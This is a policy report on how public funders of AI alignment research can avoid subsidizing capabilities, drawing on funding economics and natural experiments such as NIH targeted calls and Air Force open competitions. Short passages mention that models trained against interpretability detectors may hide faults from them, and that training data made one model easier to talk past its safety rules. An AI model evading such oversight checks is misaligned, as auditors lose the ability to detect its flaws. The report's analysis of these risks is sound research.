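# How public funders can target alignment research without subsidizing capabilities

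## What it means to target alignment research, and four ways the money can miss

Governments now fund research on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems behave as people intend and on understanding how those systems work internally. Companies already spend heavily on making AI more powerful, so public funders generally want their money to improve safety specifically. This is hard because much of the knowledge that helps make AI safer also helps make it more powerful. Funders in medicine, defence and energy have faced a similar problem for decades, and economists and auditors have studied how well they handled it.

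A hypothetical grant illustrates the difficulty. A public funder gives a university laboratory £1 million (the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project makes real grants of that size) to build a tool that identifies what the internal features of a language model represent. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer before it produces the next word. A feature is a pattern in those numbers that corresponds to a concept, such as French text, a harmful request or a doubtful claim. The model acquires these features during training, without engineers putting them there or labeling them. The laboratory's tool would find and label them.

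### Alignment, interpretability and capabilities

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably act as intended and not take harmful actions of their own. Published definitions share this core idea but vary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, defines alignment as making AI meet "intended behaviour, goals, and values", and adds that current work concentrates on behaviour. According to the 2025 edition, this is because scientists still largely cannot tell what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have.

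*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes interpretability as "the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do". The example grant pays for interpretability because the funder wants to advance alignment.

Capabilities are what an AI system can do. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023), a paper for public funders of alignment work, calls a system more capable if it performs better at some set of tasks, or equally well on average across a wider set. In this report, capabilities research also includes work that makes systems cheaper or faster, since a developer who halves the cost of training a system can afford to train a bigger one.

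Interpretability researchers list uses for their work in both alignment and capabilities, so the three definitions are harder to separate than they look on paper. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review prepared for the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, names monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning as a goal of the field. It also names better training and faster operation, for instance by finding which parts of a computation a model can skip without changing its answer.

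Two experiments from 2026 show how close these uses are. Developers usually finish a language model by training it on pairs of answers, one marked as preferred and one as rejected, and nobody reads all the pairs. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) used a feature-finding tool to list the concepts that statistically separate preferred answers from rejected ones. The method helped the researchers find that training on Dolci, a widely used public dataset, made a model easier to talk into breaking its safety rules. The £1 million is meant to uncover hidden flaws like this one.

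The team then used the same features to change what the model learns. Let r(x, y) be the reward that training assigns to answer y for prompt x, and let s(x, y) be the tool's score for how strongly the answer expresses some unwanted concept. One of their corrections replaces the reward with

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ s(x, y)

where λ sets the strength. The model no longer gains from expressing the concept. Change the minus sign to a plus and the model learns more of it. Bhalla and colleagues amplified concepts in order to strengthen safeguards, and also to make a model more playful. The formula puts no limit on which concept an engineer may choose, so a company could try it on whatever makes its product sell.

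The other experiment comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to estimate from a model's activations whether a claim was likely to be false, then used similar estimates as the reward in further training. The finished system was 58% less likely than the original model to hallucinate (present falsehoods as fact). Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the model itself becoming more truthful; the rest came from machinery that flags and corrects doubtful claims while the model is in use. Grading a correction with probes cost about a ninetieth as much as having a stronger model check it.

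Is a model that hallucinates less better aligned, or more capable? The answer turns on what "alignment" means, and Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three meanings in current use:

- **Task reliability:** a system is aligned if it does what its developers or users want. Aligning it then amounts to making it better at its tasks.
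- **Social judiciousness:** a system is misaligned if, in the setting where people use it, its outputs create or worsen harmful social trends. Fewer falsehoods would usually count as progress.
- **Takeover avoidance:** a system is misaligned if it pursues undesirable effects in the real world. The danger here is a highly competent system with the wrong aims, and a firmer grasp of facts could increase it unless specific countermeasures come too.

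If "alignment" means task reliability, a funder who writes only "alignment" in a call for proposals invites almost any work that improves a product.

Using the laboratory's tool for training could also make it unreliable for auditors. A February 2026 essay, *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, warns that a model trained against a detector may end up with the same fault in a form the detector misses. The essay leaves open whether Goodfire's approach avoids this problem.

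### What a funder can control

Funders have several instruments for paying researchers, and these differ mainly in who chooses the topic and what happens after the award.

With an investigator-initiated grant, the researcher proposes the topic. A panel of other scientists scores the proposals, and the funder pays for the best. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, supports a large part of its science this way. The funder can choose only among the proposals it receives, so the feature tool would get its £1 million only if a laboratory happened to propose it and the panel scored it highly.

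In a targeted call, the funder goes first by announcing a topic, setting money aside for it and inviting proposals. The NIH version is the request for applications (RFA). Researchers still choose their methods, and after the award they often have about as much freedom as with an ordinary grant. The funder therefore has to do most of its steering through the wording of the call and the selection of winners. A targeted call is the simplest form of directed programme, which is research funding where the funder sets the topic or goal.

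In a managed contract programme, the funder stays involved through a programme manager, who recruits teams, writes goals into their contracts and releases money as they reach milestones, which are results both sides have agreed the project must achieve by a set date. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is the best-known user of this model. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) also employs programme directors, and its *Funded projects* lists the teams in its Safeguarded AI programme. For the example grant, a milestone might require the tool to find, by month 18, ten flaws that the funder has planted in a test model. The manager can redirect or drop a team that falls short. This model requires goals specific enough to test and a manager who understands the work.

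With a prize, the funder publishes a target and gives the £1 million only to the team that reaches it, without having to guess beforehand which teams are good. Entrants must finance the work themselves, which favours companies and rich laboratories. They will also aim at the target exactly as written, and a tool that finds every planted flaw would win even if it were useless on real ones.

### Four ways to miss

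**Relabelling** happens before the award, when researchers describe work they would have done anyway in the funder's terms so that it qualifies. Suppose the laboratory already plans to study features to find computations a model can skip, making it cheaper to run. It writes an application about exposing hidden flaws, wins the £1 million and carries out its original plan. Guest and colleagues think this is hard to prevent, partly because reasonable people disagree about whether a given project mainly serves alignment or capabilities, and partly because both need the same computing power and expertise. They expect the most trouble where a funder gives out large sums under a broad or vague definition.

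**Drift** occurs when a project moves away from the funder's goal after it is funded. Here the team sincerely intends to do the work it proposed and is honest with the funder throughout. In the first year, it notices that its feature labels make a good training signal. Papers on training attract citations and job offers, while the search for hidden flaws goes slowly. By the end, the tool labels the features that matter for accuracy on standard tests, and the final report covers the flaws in only a few pages.

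**Displacement** can occur even when the project goes to plan. A grant displaces the recipient's own money if it pays for on-target work that the recipient would have funded anyway. Suppose the laboratory had set aside £600,000 for a smaller version of the tool. The £1 million then buys only £400,000 of additional interpretability research and frees £600,000 for the laboratory's next priority. If that is a larger training run, the public has in effect paid for it, even though every receipt is for interpretability work. If it is more safety work, the funder has little to complain about. The risk is greatest for work with commercial value. As Guest and colleagues point out, companies already have strong reasons to make their systems more useful, and public money for alignment work of that kind may replace their own.

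**Spillover** is the use of on-target results for a purpose other than the funder's. The laboratory builds and publishes the tool it promised, with money that nobody else would have provided. Auditors use the tool to find flaws, but engineers at an AI company use the same code to choose better training data for their next model. Such research is called dual-use because its results can serve both the intended purpose and a harmful or unwanted one. How much the spillover matters depends on what the engineers would have achieved without the tool. Guest and colleagues suspect that the effect may be small at the margin, because so many people already work on capabilities deliberately.

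### Subsidizing capabilities and advancing them

Relabelling, drift and displacement all lead the public funder to subsidize capabilities work, either directly or by freeing up someone else's budget. Spillover involves no subsidy. The funder gets the alignment research it paid for, but the results also advance capabilities, and even a flawless alignment project may advance them a good deal. A subsidy can also fail to advance capabilities, as when a relabelled project fails.

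The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Guest and colleagues suggest countering relabelling by having applicants explain in detail why their project reduces risk in particular, and then having critics look for flaws in the explanation. Funders can address drift by setting milestones and keeping the right to stop payment. To address displacement, they need to ask what the recipient would have spent without the grant, and to prefer work that companies neglect. Guest and colleagues' examples of such work are research on keeping AI systems from gaining more power than they need, and deliberately creating small misaligned models to study. They add that experts disagree about which projects qualify.

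None of this does much about spillover, which can happen even when nothing is wrong with the project. To reduce it, the funder can choose topics whose results help safety more than capabilities, or limit who sees the results. Guest and colleagues propose that funders consider sharing some dual-use findings only with people who work on safeguards. They concede that this will often be the wrong choice, because it goes against scientific norms of openness and makes findings harder to check. Restricting a project's papers would also make drift harder to catch, because the funder would lose the help of outside researchers who might notice it when reading them.

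A strict rule against funding any research that benefits capabilities would prevent the subsidy, but it would also exclude most alignment research. Making a model hallucinate less usually benefits the public. The objection to paying for that work from an alignment budget is that somebody else probably would have paid for it, while safety work that nobody else wants to fund goes unfunded.

### Two questions for the evidence

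Whether a funder can target alignment research effectively depends on two empirical questions. The first is whether offering money for a narrow goal leads researchers to do work toward it that they would not otherwise have done. The second is what share of the results from on-target work ends up serving some other purpose.

Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions, and all have limits. Economic theory can predict which way incentives push and when leakage should be large, but not the size of these effects. The best evidence on how much funding steers research comes from natural experiments, in which a rule or an accident sends money to some researchers or topics and not to similar ones. The unfunded group shows roughly what would have happened without the money. Most of these experiments come from fields other than AI.

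Tracing studies follow citations from grants to papers to patents. They are good at showing where results went. For example, about half of the patents that derive from NIH grants concern a disease other than the one the grant was for. But they reveal little about what would have happened without the grant, and they miss knowledge that spreads when people talk or change jobs. Measurements of AI research itself concern the right field, but the record is short, and two things can improve together without one causing the other.

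Auditors can determine whether a recipient did the contracted work. That may catch relabelling and drift, but not displacement, which doesn't show up in the accounts. Programme evaluations describe how managers and milestones worked in practice, but they usually lack a comparison group, and the funder itself often pays for them. Oversight records come mostly from the review of dangerous biology research. They show which projects reviewers stopped or changed, but not what never reached the reviewers.

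## What economic theory predicts about steering research and about leakage

### Why governments pay for research at all

In the standard economic argument for public research funding, spillover is the main benefit. Richard Nelson made this argument in a 1959 article on basic scientific research, and Kenneth Arrow gave it a more general form in 1962. A company that makes a discovery pays the whole cost but captures only part of the value, because rivals, customers and researchers in other fields can use the knowledge too. Patents and secrecy let the company capture more of the value, but keeping people from using knowledge is wasteful, because knowledge does not run out when more people use it. Companies left to themselves therefore do too little research, and governments have a reason to pay for more.

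Myers (2023), in the lecture slides *The Economics of Science*, cites a model in which companies would do about 25% more research if they took account of its spillovers, the knowledge that others gain from it.

Some spillovers that economists count as benefits are harms for a funder who wants to avoid advancing AI capabilities. If AI companies use the £1 million feature tool to train stronger models, an economist would normally record a higher return on the grant, while the alignment funder would record a harm. Both would record a gain if a hospital used the tool to check its diagnostic software. A published total for spillovers therefore doesn't measure harm, and the share that reaches capabilities needs to be measured separately.

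The general argument for funding safety still holds when the sign changes. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company bears the full cost of its safety measures but cannot capture all the benefits, so each company has a reason to let others pay.

Choosing topics is harder because the research that companies neglect most is also the research whose uses are hardest to foresee. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"*, which looks back on the 1959 article, Nelson holds that the inventions basic research makes possible are unpredictable but often numerous, and that its results should therefore be public. An alignment funder who follows this advice will cause less displacement than one who funds narrow commercial work, but more spillover.

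### Why researchers crowd into the leading technology

Researchers motivated by profit tend to converge on whatever pays now. The economist Daron Acemoglu explained one reason in "Diversity and Technological Progress" (2011). In his model, a researcher can improve the technology people already use or an alternative that will become valuable later. The alternative has no market yet, and by the time it does, somebody else has probably built a better version and takes the profit. The early work is useful because the later version builds on it, but it earns its inventor nothing, so too few people work on alternatives. Methods for supervising AI systems much more capable than today's seem to be a good example of such an alternative.

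Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, studied how a government could move researchers who have already crowded in. Their economy has a clean technology and a dirty one, and the dirty one starts well ahead. In each period, every scientist chooses which to work on. A success improves a machine by a fixed percentage, so it adds more to a machine that is already good. The expected profit from clean research, relative to dirty research, is

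Π_c / Π_d = (η_c / η_d) × (p_c / p_d)^(1/(1−α)) × (L_c / L_d) × (A_c / A_d)

where η is a scientist's chance of success, p the price of what the sector produces, L the number of workers in the sector, A the average quality of its machines, and α a constant between 0 and 1 that reflects how heavily production relies on machines. The price term favours the backward clean sector, because its output is scarce. The terms for workers and quality favour the dirty sector if customers can easily switch between the two products. In that case they outweigh the price term, and every scientist works on dirty machines. The gap widens, which makes the same choice even more attractive in the next period.

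A subsidy can break this cycle by raising the profit from clean research. If it is large enough, scientists switch to clean research, and clean machines start to catch up with dirty ones. Eventually clean research is more profitable even without the subsidy, so the subsidy can end. When the two products are very close substitutes, a temporary subsidy can prevent an environmental disaster if the environment is healthy enough at the start. When they are weaker substitutes, dirty production continues to grow even after all research has moved to clean technology.

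Taxing the dirty technology makes the subsidy's job easier. Suppose, purely for illustration, that clean research earns a tenth as much as dirty research:

1. With a subsidy alone, the government must raise the profit from clean research tenfold before scientists switch. In this simple version, a smaller subsidy moves nobody.
2. A 50% tax on profits from dirty research halves what a scientist gives up by switching. A fivefold increase is now enough.
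3. A tax on dirty products, such as a carbon tax, also shrinks the market for dirty machines and so makes improving them less profitable. And it cuts pollution immediately, whereas a research subsidy does so only once better clean machines have replaced dirty ones.

Acemoglu and colleagues find that the best policy combines a carbon tax with a research subsidy. In one version of their numerical example, a government that has only the tax must start it 40 times higher than it would alongside a subsidy. A research funder, by contrast, can subsidize alignment work but cannot tax capabilities work. It must therefore close the whole gap in rewards through subsidies, and it can do nothing about harm from the leading technology in the meantime. If the funder waits while researchers improve the leading technology, the gap grows and the eventual subsidy has to last longer.

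Car-industry patents provide some evidence for the mechanism. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Philippe Aghion and other economists compared these patents across 80 countries. Firms that faced higher fuel prices, including tax, patented more clean technology and less dirty technology. Firms with a history of dirty patents also tended to keep producing them. But higher fuel prices make dirty technology more expensive to use, and an alignment funder has no equivalent way to discourage capabilities research.

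The comparison with clean energy fails in several ways. The model has a fixed number of scientists, so every scientist who moves into clean research leaves dirty research, but an AI company that loses a researcher to an alignment grant can hire a replacement. Switching fields is also free in the model, whereas natural experiments have found that it can be expensive. And in the main version, no knowledge passes from one sector's research to the other's. Acemoglu and colleagues say that their results still hold with some spillover under certain conditions, but the model cannot predict how much spillover to expect from alignment work.

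The biggest difference is that alignment does not replace capabilities the way solar power can replace coal. It is more like a filter on a power station's chimney. Acemoglu and colleagues briefly analyse this case, in which researchers can either make machines more productive or make them pollute less. Subsidies can still prevent disaster in this case, but they have to be permanent, because the cleaner machines never displace the productive ones. If alignment works the same way, a funder should not expect a burst of grants to make the field self-sustaining.

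Fitting a filter to a power station can encourage its operators to run it for longer. Guest and colleagues describe a similar problem in alignment, which they call the "dangerous valley". Partial progress on alignment may make a system safe enough for its developer to release profitably, but not safe enough for the release to benefit society. In that case, even research that gives engineers no new ideas about capabilities could increase the risk.

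### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Differential technological development applies similar reasoning to dangerous technologies in general. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002. He argued that bans on profitable technologies are hard to enforce, but that society can slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, names the Mohists of ancient China as a possible precursor. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking other states, and they spread knowledge of how to defend cities.

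Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into a principle that governments could use to set research priorities. A funder following it looks across many technologies for ones that reduce another technology's risks or replace it at lower risk, then tries to speed up their development. They cite low-emission energy as a precedent.

One objection is that safety and capabilities work overlap, which Blomquist and colleagues call "safety-capability entanglement". They add that some safety measures need advanced capabilities to work. A forum post, *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, raises the same difficulty about making AI systems better at conceptual reasoning so that they can help with safety, because the weaknesses that limit AI's usefulness for alignment also limit it elsewhere. This is a good reason to doubt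 that a funder can find research with no effect on capabilities, but the policy only requires that some projects help safety more than others do, relative to what they add to capabilities.

The other objection is that nobody can foresee the effects well enough to choose. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives the example of a missile shield, which looks defensive but may make a country readier to strike first because it feels protected from retaliation. More strikingly, Bostrom's own 2002 paper listed superintelligence among the technologies especially worth promoting, partly because it could help defend against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now classify work on superintelligence that way.

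Nielsen accepts that the classification is often fairly clear for existing technologies, such as flame-retardant building materials, but worries mainly about long-run effects. He recommends regular reassessment by independent evaluators with different outlooks. For an alignment programme, this favours judging each project by its likely uses over the next few years and reassessing it at renewal, rather than certifying a whole field as safe.

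### When a leaky grant still helps

Guest and colleagues argue that society should aim for a high ratio of progress on safeguards to progress on capabilities. A simple condition shows when a grant raises the ratio of the accumulated stocks. Let A be the stock of useful alignment knowledge and K the stock of capabilities, each measured by what it would cost to produce. A grant of size G adds aG to A and cG to K. The ratio rises if

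(A + aG) / (K + cG) > A / K

Multiplying out and cancelling the common terms gives

a / A > c / K

So the grant helps if it increases alignment by a larger percentage than it increases capabilities.

The following numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured either stock. Let A = 100, K = 100,000 and G = 1, in units of £1 million. Suppose half the grant produces alignment research and half leaks into capabilities, so a = c = 0.5. Alignment grows by 0.5% and capabilities by 0.0005%, so the grant passes easily, even though the funder would consider half the money wasted. The ratio would fall only if the grant added more than 500 units to capabilities.

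Now suppose that the leak is an idea that everyone can use, and that it raises all of K by a fraction e. The ratio rises only if

aG / A > e

With the same numbers, the grant fails once e exceeds 0.5%.

| What the grant does | A | K | Alignment per 1,000 units of capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grant | 100 | 100,000 | 1.000 |
| Half the money leaks | 100.5 | 100,000.5 | 1.005 |
| An idea raises K by 0.1% | 100.5 | 100,100 | 1.004 |
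| An idea raises K by 0.5% | 100.5 | 100,500 | 1.000 |
| An idea raises K by 2% | 100.5 | 102,000 | 0.985 |

The results differ because money and ideas leak in different ways. £1 million cannot buy £500 million of ordinary capabilities research, even if the laboratory misuses all of it. But an idea can be worth that much because every company can use it at once, and its value increases as the industry grows. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that spread from alignment research into commercial products.

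A funder does not need every grant to pass. If one grant in a hundred produced an idea that raised capabilities by 20%, and the others leaked nothing, the average would be 0.2% per grant and the programme would still raise the ratio. And e should include only what the grant changes, so if another team would have found the idea six months later, most of the effect is temporary.

But alignment results can be shared ideas too. If a grant raises A by a fraction f, the ratio rises whenever f is greater than e, whatever the size of the two stocks, so the gap between 100 and 100,000 no longer matters. For research that produces general ideas, the funder therefore has to compare how much the idea helps each side and can't rely on the size of the AI industry for reassurance.

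### Caring about the date instead of the ratio

Someone who mainly wants to delay dangerous capabilities may reject the condition, because any addition to K makes them arrive sooner, even if A grows faster.

The online essay *A note about differential technological development* defends this view with a toy model in which aligning a very powerful AI system takes 1,000 person-years of research. Many people can share 900 of them. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years from start to finish, however many people work on them. If the dangerous system is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Research could complete all 900 shareable person-years but also bring the system forward by two years. That would improve the ratio enormously, but it would leave only 24 years, which is too little time to finish the 25-year pieces.

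The argument's strength depends on how much alignment research has to happen in sequence, which commenters on the essay dispute. One notes that engineering work usually divides well among many people, and another suggests that aligned systems at roughly human level could help align their successors. A third asks for numbers and doubts that effects on timing outweigh effects on, for instance, the attitudes of AI developers.

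Suppose, again for illustration, that K doubles every year and that danger begins at some fixed level of K. Raising K by a fraction e then brings the danger forward by ln(1 + e) / ln 2 years. The grant that leaks half its money brings it forward by about four minutes. An idea that raises K by 0.5% brings it forward by two and a half days, and one that raises K by 10% does so by seven weeks. So even a funder who cares only about when the danger begins has little reason to worry about modest sums leaking. The dispute is about ideas, and about whether calendar time or the amount of completed work limits alignment.

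### What the size of private AI spending shows

People often defend leaky grants by pointing out that companies already spend far more. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion in capital spending for the year. The UK's Alignment Project opened in 2025 with about £15 million, and ARIA budgeted £59 million for Safeguarded AI over several years. Together, the two programmes come to roughly $100 million, less than a seven-thousandth of the companies' planned spending for one year.

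If every pound of the two programmes went into capabilities work of ordinary productivity, AI progress would barely change. This is good evidence that misdirected grants won't noticeably speed up the industry by adding to its budget. But the comparison with capital spending is loose, because that spending mostly pays for buildings, chips and other equipment, some of it for purposes other than AI. Public money is probably a larger share of what the world spends on looking for new ideas.

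The same figures make shared ideas look more worrying. An idea that made $740 billion of equipment 1% more productive would be worth about $7.4 billion, or 74 times the two public programmes combined. As companies spend more, the concern shifts from leaked grant money to leaked ideas that are useful to them.

Even if the argument from proportion is right, the public may not get the alignment research it paid for. A laboratory that wins £1 million by relabelling its capabilities work has almost no effect on K, but it also adds nothing to A, and it takes money that another laboratory would have spent on alignment research. For a small programme, the loss of that research is probably the main harm from relabelling.

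### Paying for what can be measured

Funders can try to prevent that loss by paying only for results. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in "Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses" (1991) why this can backfire. They considered a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, a bonus for the measured ones leads the worker to spend less time on the rest. For example, teachers paid by test scores may raise scores but do less to encourage students' curiosity.

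With one measured task and one unmeasured task, the best bonus for each unit of measured work is

b = (v_m − k v_u) / (1 + R)

Here v_m is the value to the employer of an extra hour of measured work, v_u is the same for unmeasured work, and k is the number of unmeasured hours that each extra measured hour displaces. R is zero or more, and rises when the measure is noisy or the worker dislikes risk. If k is one half and an hour of unmeasured work is worth twice as much as an hour of measured work, the best bonus is zero. A fixed salary works better than any bonus in this case, provided the worker will do some of the unmeasured task without a bonus.

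This problem is severe in alignment research. The milestone of ten planted flaws, for example, gives the laboratory a reason to study how people plant flaws. The funder cares about flaws that nobody knows of yet, which it cannot count in advance. Accuracy, speed and cost are much easier to measure, and companies also want to improve them. So a funder that insists on numerical targets may push its own projects toward capabilities, even if nobody relabels capabilities work as alignment.

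A fixed grant avoids creating this pressure but does not remove the pull of citations and job offers. Holmström and Milgrom's analysis suggests two responses besides a bonus. An employer can restrict other activities that compete for the worker's time, or assign measured and unmeasured tasks to different people. For the feature tool, the funder could pay one team by the number of planted flaws it finds and give another team a fixed budget to search for real ones.

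## Natural experiments on whether money changes what researchers work on

Money for alignment research adds to the field only if somebody does work they would not otherwise have done. New graduates can do some of that work, but a funder who wants results soon needs established researchers to change topics. Economists have measured how willing researchers are to do this, mostly in medicine and defence. Scientists generally apply for funding for work close to what they already do, and getting them to move to even a slightly different topic is expensive.

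### The price of a small change of direction

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to change topics by studying which of them applied for requests for applications (RFAs) at the NIH and which did not. NIH staff said they use RFAs largely to fill gaps where the agency has no active grants, according to the paper's online appendix. Members of Congress also press for research on particular diseases. Few scientists were already proposing the work described in an RFA written to fill a gap, so it is a fair test of whether funding can redirect research.

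Myers needed to know how far each call was from each scientist's past work, and used a formula that compares two texts:

Sim(a, b) = Σ_j w_j(a) × w_j(b), where w_j(x) = λ_j(x) / √f_j

Here j indexes topics, f_j is how common topic j is in the literature, and λ_j(x) grows with the number of times document x mentions topic j. Two documents score high when both often mention the same rare topics. For example, both mentioning dengue raises the score much more than both mentioning cells.

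For a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys, testing a dengue vaccine in the same species would be an unusually close next project. A DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV would be about as close as the average NIH applicant's next project. The difference in closeness between those two options is roughly one standard deviation, so the "redirection" in these results is often a change that an outsider would hardly notice.

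Myers then modelled the decision to apply. In simplified form, a scientist's chance of applying to a given RFA is

Pr(apply) = α + σS + φP + δn + controls

where S is the similarity between the scientist's past work and the call, P is the money set aside, and n is the number of rivals the scientist expects. Rivals matter because a large pot of money attracts them, and they put other people off. An analysis that ignores them makes money look weaker than it is. Nobody can observe what a scientist expected, so Myers estimated it:

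1. Predict every scientist's chance of applying from similarity and money alone.
2. For each RFA, add up the predicted chances of all the other scientists. The total is the number of rivals a well-informed scientist would expect.
3. Estimate the equation again with that number included.

This assumes that the similarity of one scientist's work to a call affects other scientists only by making that scientist more likely to compete. In one version of the estimates, accounting for rivals raised the effect of money by almost three-quarters. Even so, a one-standard-deviation increase in similarity raised the chance of applying about four times as much as a one-standard-deviation increase in money.

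The two effects together give the elasticity of science, which is the percentage change in similarity that 1% more expected funding can buy while leaving the scientist just as likely to apply:

elasticity = (φP) / (σS) ≈ 0.1

At an elasticity of 0.1, 10% more money produces a move of about 1%. *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* (Dinerstein 2019), which summarizes a draft, equates one standard deviation with work that is about 30% less similar. A 30% move needs 300% more money, or four times the original amount. The draft's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives the same fourfold figure and puts the extra cost at $1 million a year.

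A request for applications (RFA) reaches few researchers. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity to an RFA has roughly 100 times the effect on applying that being at the 80th percentile has. Of the roughly 140,000 potential applicants in Myers's data, the closest 1,400 or so account for most of the response. Someone at the 80th percentile is closer to the RFA than about 112,000 others and still barely responds. Attracting anyone much further away probably costs more than the elasticity of 0.1 suggests.

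Myers also used award sizes to gauge the cost of switching topics. If switching were free, scientists would apply for RFAs until those paid no better than ordinary grants, so a lasting gap in pay indicates what switching costs them. First-year RFA awards were about 9% larger than awards in comparable open competitions, and about 22% larger when the same scientists' awards of both kinds were compared. These gaps are much smaller than a fourfold increase because most of the scientists who apply need to change their research only slightly.

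Every winner receives this premium, including those who hardly had to change topic. In the £1 million feature tool example, a laboratory that already studies features would collect the extra money meant to attract outsiders. However, Myers finds that more productive scientists pursued RFAs, and their extra productivity may have more than covered the additional cost to the NIH.

### Whether the new direction lasts

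Accounts disagree about whether RFA winners' change of direction lasted. Dinerstein reports that many went back to their main interests when the award ended. Mancuso and Broström (2023), in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, similarly describe the published article as finding that winners' papers start out close to the call but become less similar to it after a few years. But Myers's own lecture slides give "yes" as the answer to whether redirections persist.

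Both descriptions could be accurate, because similarity to the call can fall from its peak and still be higher than it would have been without the award. The more serious limitation is that the published analysis follows scientists for five years after the funding decision, while RFA grants typically last four, so it covers little of what they do after the money runs out. In a draft quoted by Dinerstein, Myers concluded that meaningful long-run change would probably need much larger and more sustained investment. An alignment funder shouldn't assume that a researcher who takes one grant will keep working on alignment after it ends.

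Mancuso and Broström have more troubling evidence. They studied 21 targeted calls that the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research issued between 2011 and 2018. For each call, they compared the winners, the losers, and similar scientists who could have applied but did not, measuring how closely each group's later papers matched the text of the call.

Applicants moved toward the topic more than non-applicants did. But winners moved no faster than losers, and differences in how much people published did not explain this. The lack of a shift among winners was most striking for men and for junior researchers.

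Mancuso and Broström suggest that writing an application can itself change a scientist's agenda, because it generates ideas and introduces potential collaborators. Unsuccessful applicants may then find other money or do a smaller version of the project. If so, the foundation's call for proposals changed what scientists worked on, even though winning a grant seems not to have. Alternatively, people may have applied because they were already turning toward the topic, and would have continued without the call. Matching applicants with scientists who had similar records cannot fully rule this out, since a recent change of interest may not yet appear in their publications. If this explanation is right, much of the foundation's money displaced other funding.

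Descriptions of projects may also change more than the research does. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compared the text of projects in strategic health programmes in the European Union and at the NIH with the resulting papers. It found that strategic funding clearly reshaped the portfolio of funded projects but had more moderate effects on the published science, a difference it attributes to structural constraints on how health knowledge is produced. Relabelling would produce a similar pattern, so a funder that checks only abstracts and project titles will tend to overestimate its influence.

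### Tight topics and open competitions

A narrow call reaches few people, so a funder might do better to describe its needs loosely. The US Air Force has tried both approaches in its Small Business Innovation Research programme, which pays small companies for applied research, beginning with a modest award for proof of concept. Traditionally the competitions had highly specific topics, such as an affordable, durable and conductive replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. After 2018 the Air Force also ran open competitions alongside these, in which a company could propose any technology it thought the service might need.

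Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, compared the two with a method called regression discontinuity. It suits programmes that choose winners by score. Three evaluators score each proposal, the scores produce a ranking, and proposals above a cutoff get money. Comparing all winners with all losers would be misleading, because stronger companies tend to win and would probably have done better anyway. But the company just above the cutoff is usually much like the company just below it. If their fortunes then diverge sharply, the award is the likely reason. In equation form,

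Y = a + b × Win + g(rank) + e

where Y is a later outcome, such as whether the company gets a patent, and Win is 1 for winners and 0 for losers. The term g(rank) captures the gradual advantage of having a better proposal, e is chance variation, and b is the jump at the cutoff.

The method fails if companies can push themselves over the cutoff. That was hard here because the cutoff was independent of the evaluation. Howell and colleagues also found no suspicious bunching of companies around the cutoff and no abrupt change in company characteristics there. The results are most reliable for companies near the cutoff, although they were similar across the whole sample.

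The main comparison covers 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the programme.

| Later outcome | Effect of winning an open award | Open effect relative to the sample average | Effect of winning a specified award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside the programme | +11.4 percentage points | 69% | No gain |
| Venture capital investment | +12 points | 178% | No gain |
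| At least one patent | +8.9 points | 79% | No gain |
| Another award from the same programme | No effect | – | More likely |

The specified awards failed by the military's standard as well as the market's. A technology from this programme can enter military use only through a later contract outside it, and winning a specified award did not make such a contract more likely. Winners did become more likely to win further small-business awards, which suggests that narrowly specified topics help sustain a group of firms that specialize in winning these awards.

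Open competitions attracted younger companies with fewer defence ties, but Howell and colleagues argue that better applicants are only part of the explanation. Open awards also helped companies that had previously applied to specified competitions. The researchers then used a machine-learning classifier to rate how narrow the specified topics were, and found that winning under a less specific topic did increase patenting.

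The open competitions succeeded because companies often adapted something they were already building for private customers, which is uncomfortable for a funder who worries about capabilities. The Air Force learned of technologies it had not known to ask for, and winners could show investors that a very large customer was interested. Anduril, now a major maker of military hardware and software, got its first government contract through an open award in 2019.

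The Department of Defense counted the 12-point rise in venture funding as a success because it wanted technologies that sell in both markets, but an alignment funder might see the same rise as a warning. If the funder announces an open call for anything that could make AI safer, a company that already sells software for catching false statements can apply with that product. Some of what the company offers may be useful to auditors, but this kind of applicant would have built the product anyway.

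The Air Force results are evidence against pure displacement, since winners did more than near-identical losers. But some of the additional activity was commercial. If an alignment award had the same effect, it would attract private money to the company's product, and the company might spend that money on making its models more capable. This spending would work against the funder's goal and could exceed the grant.

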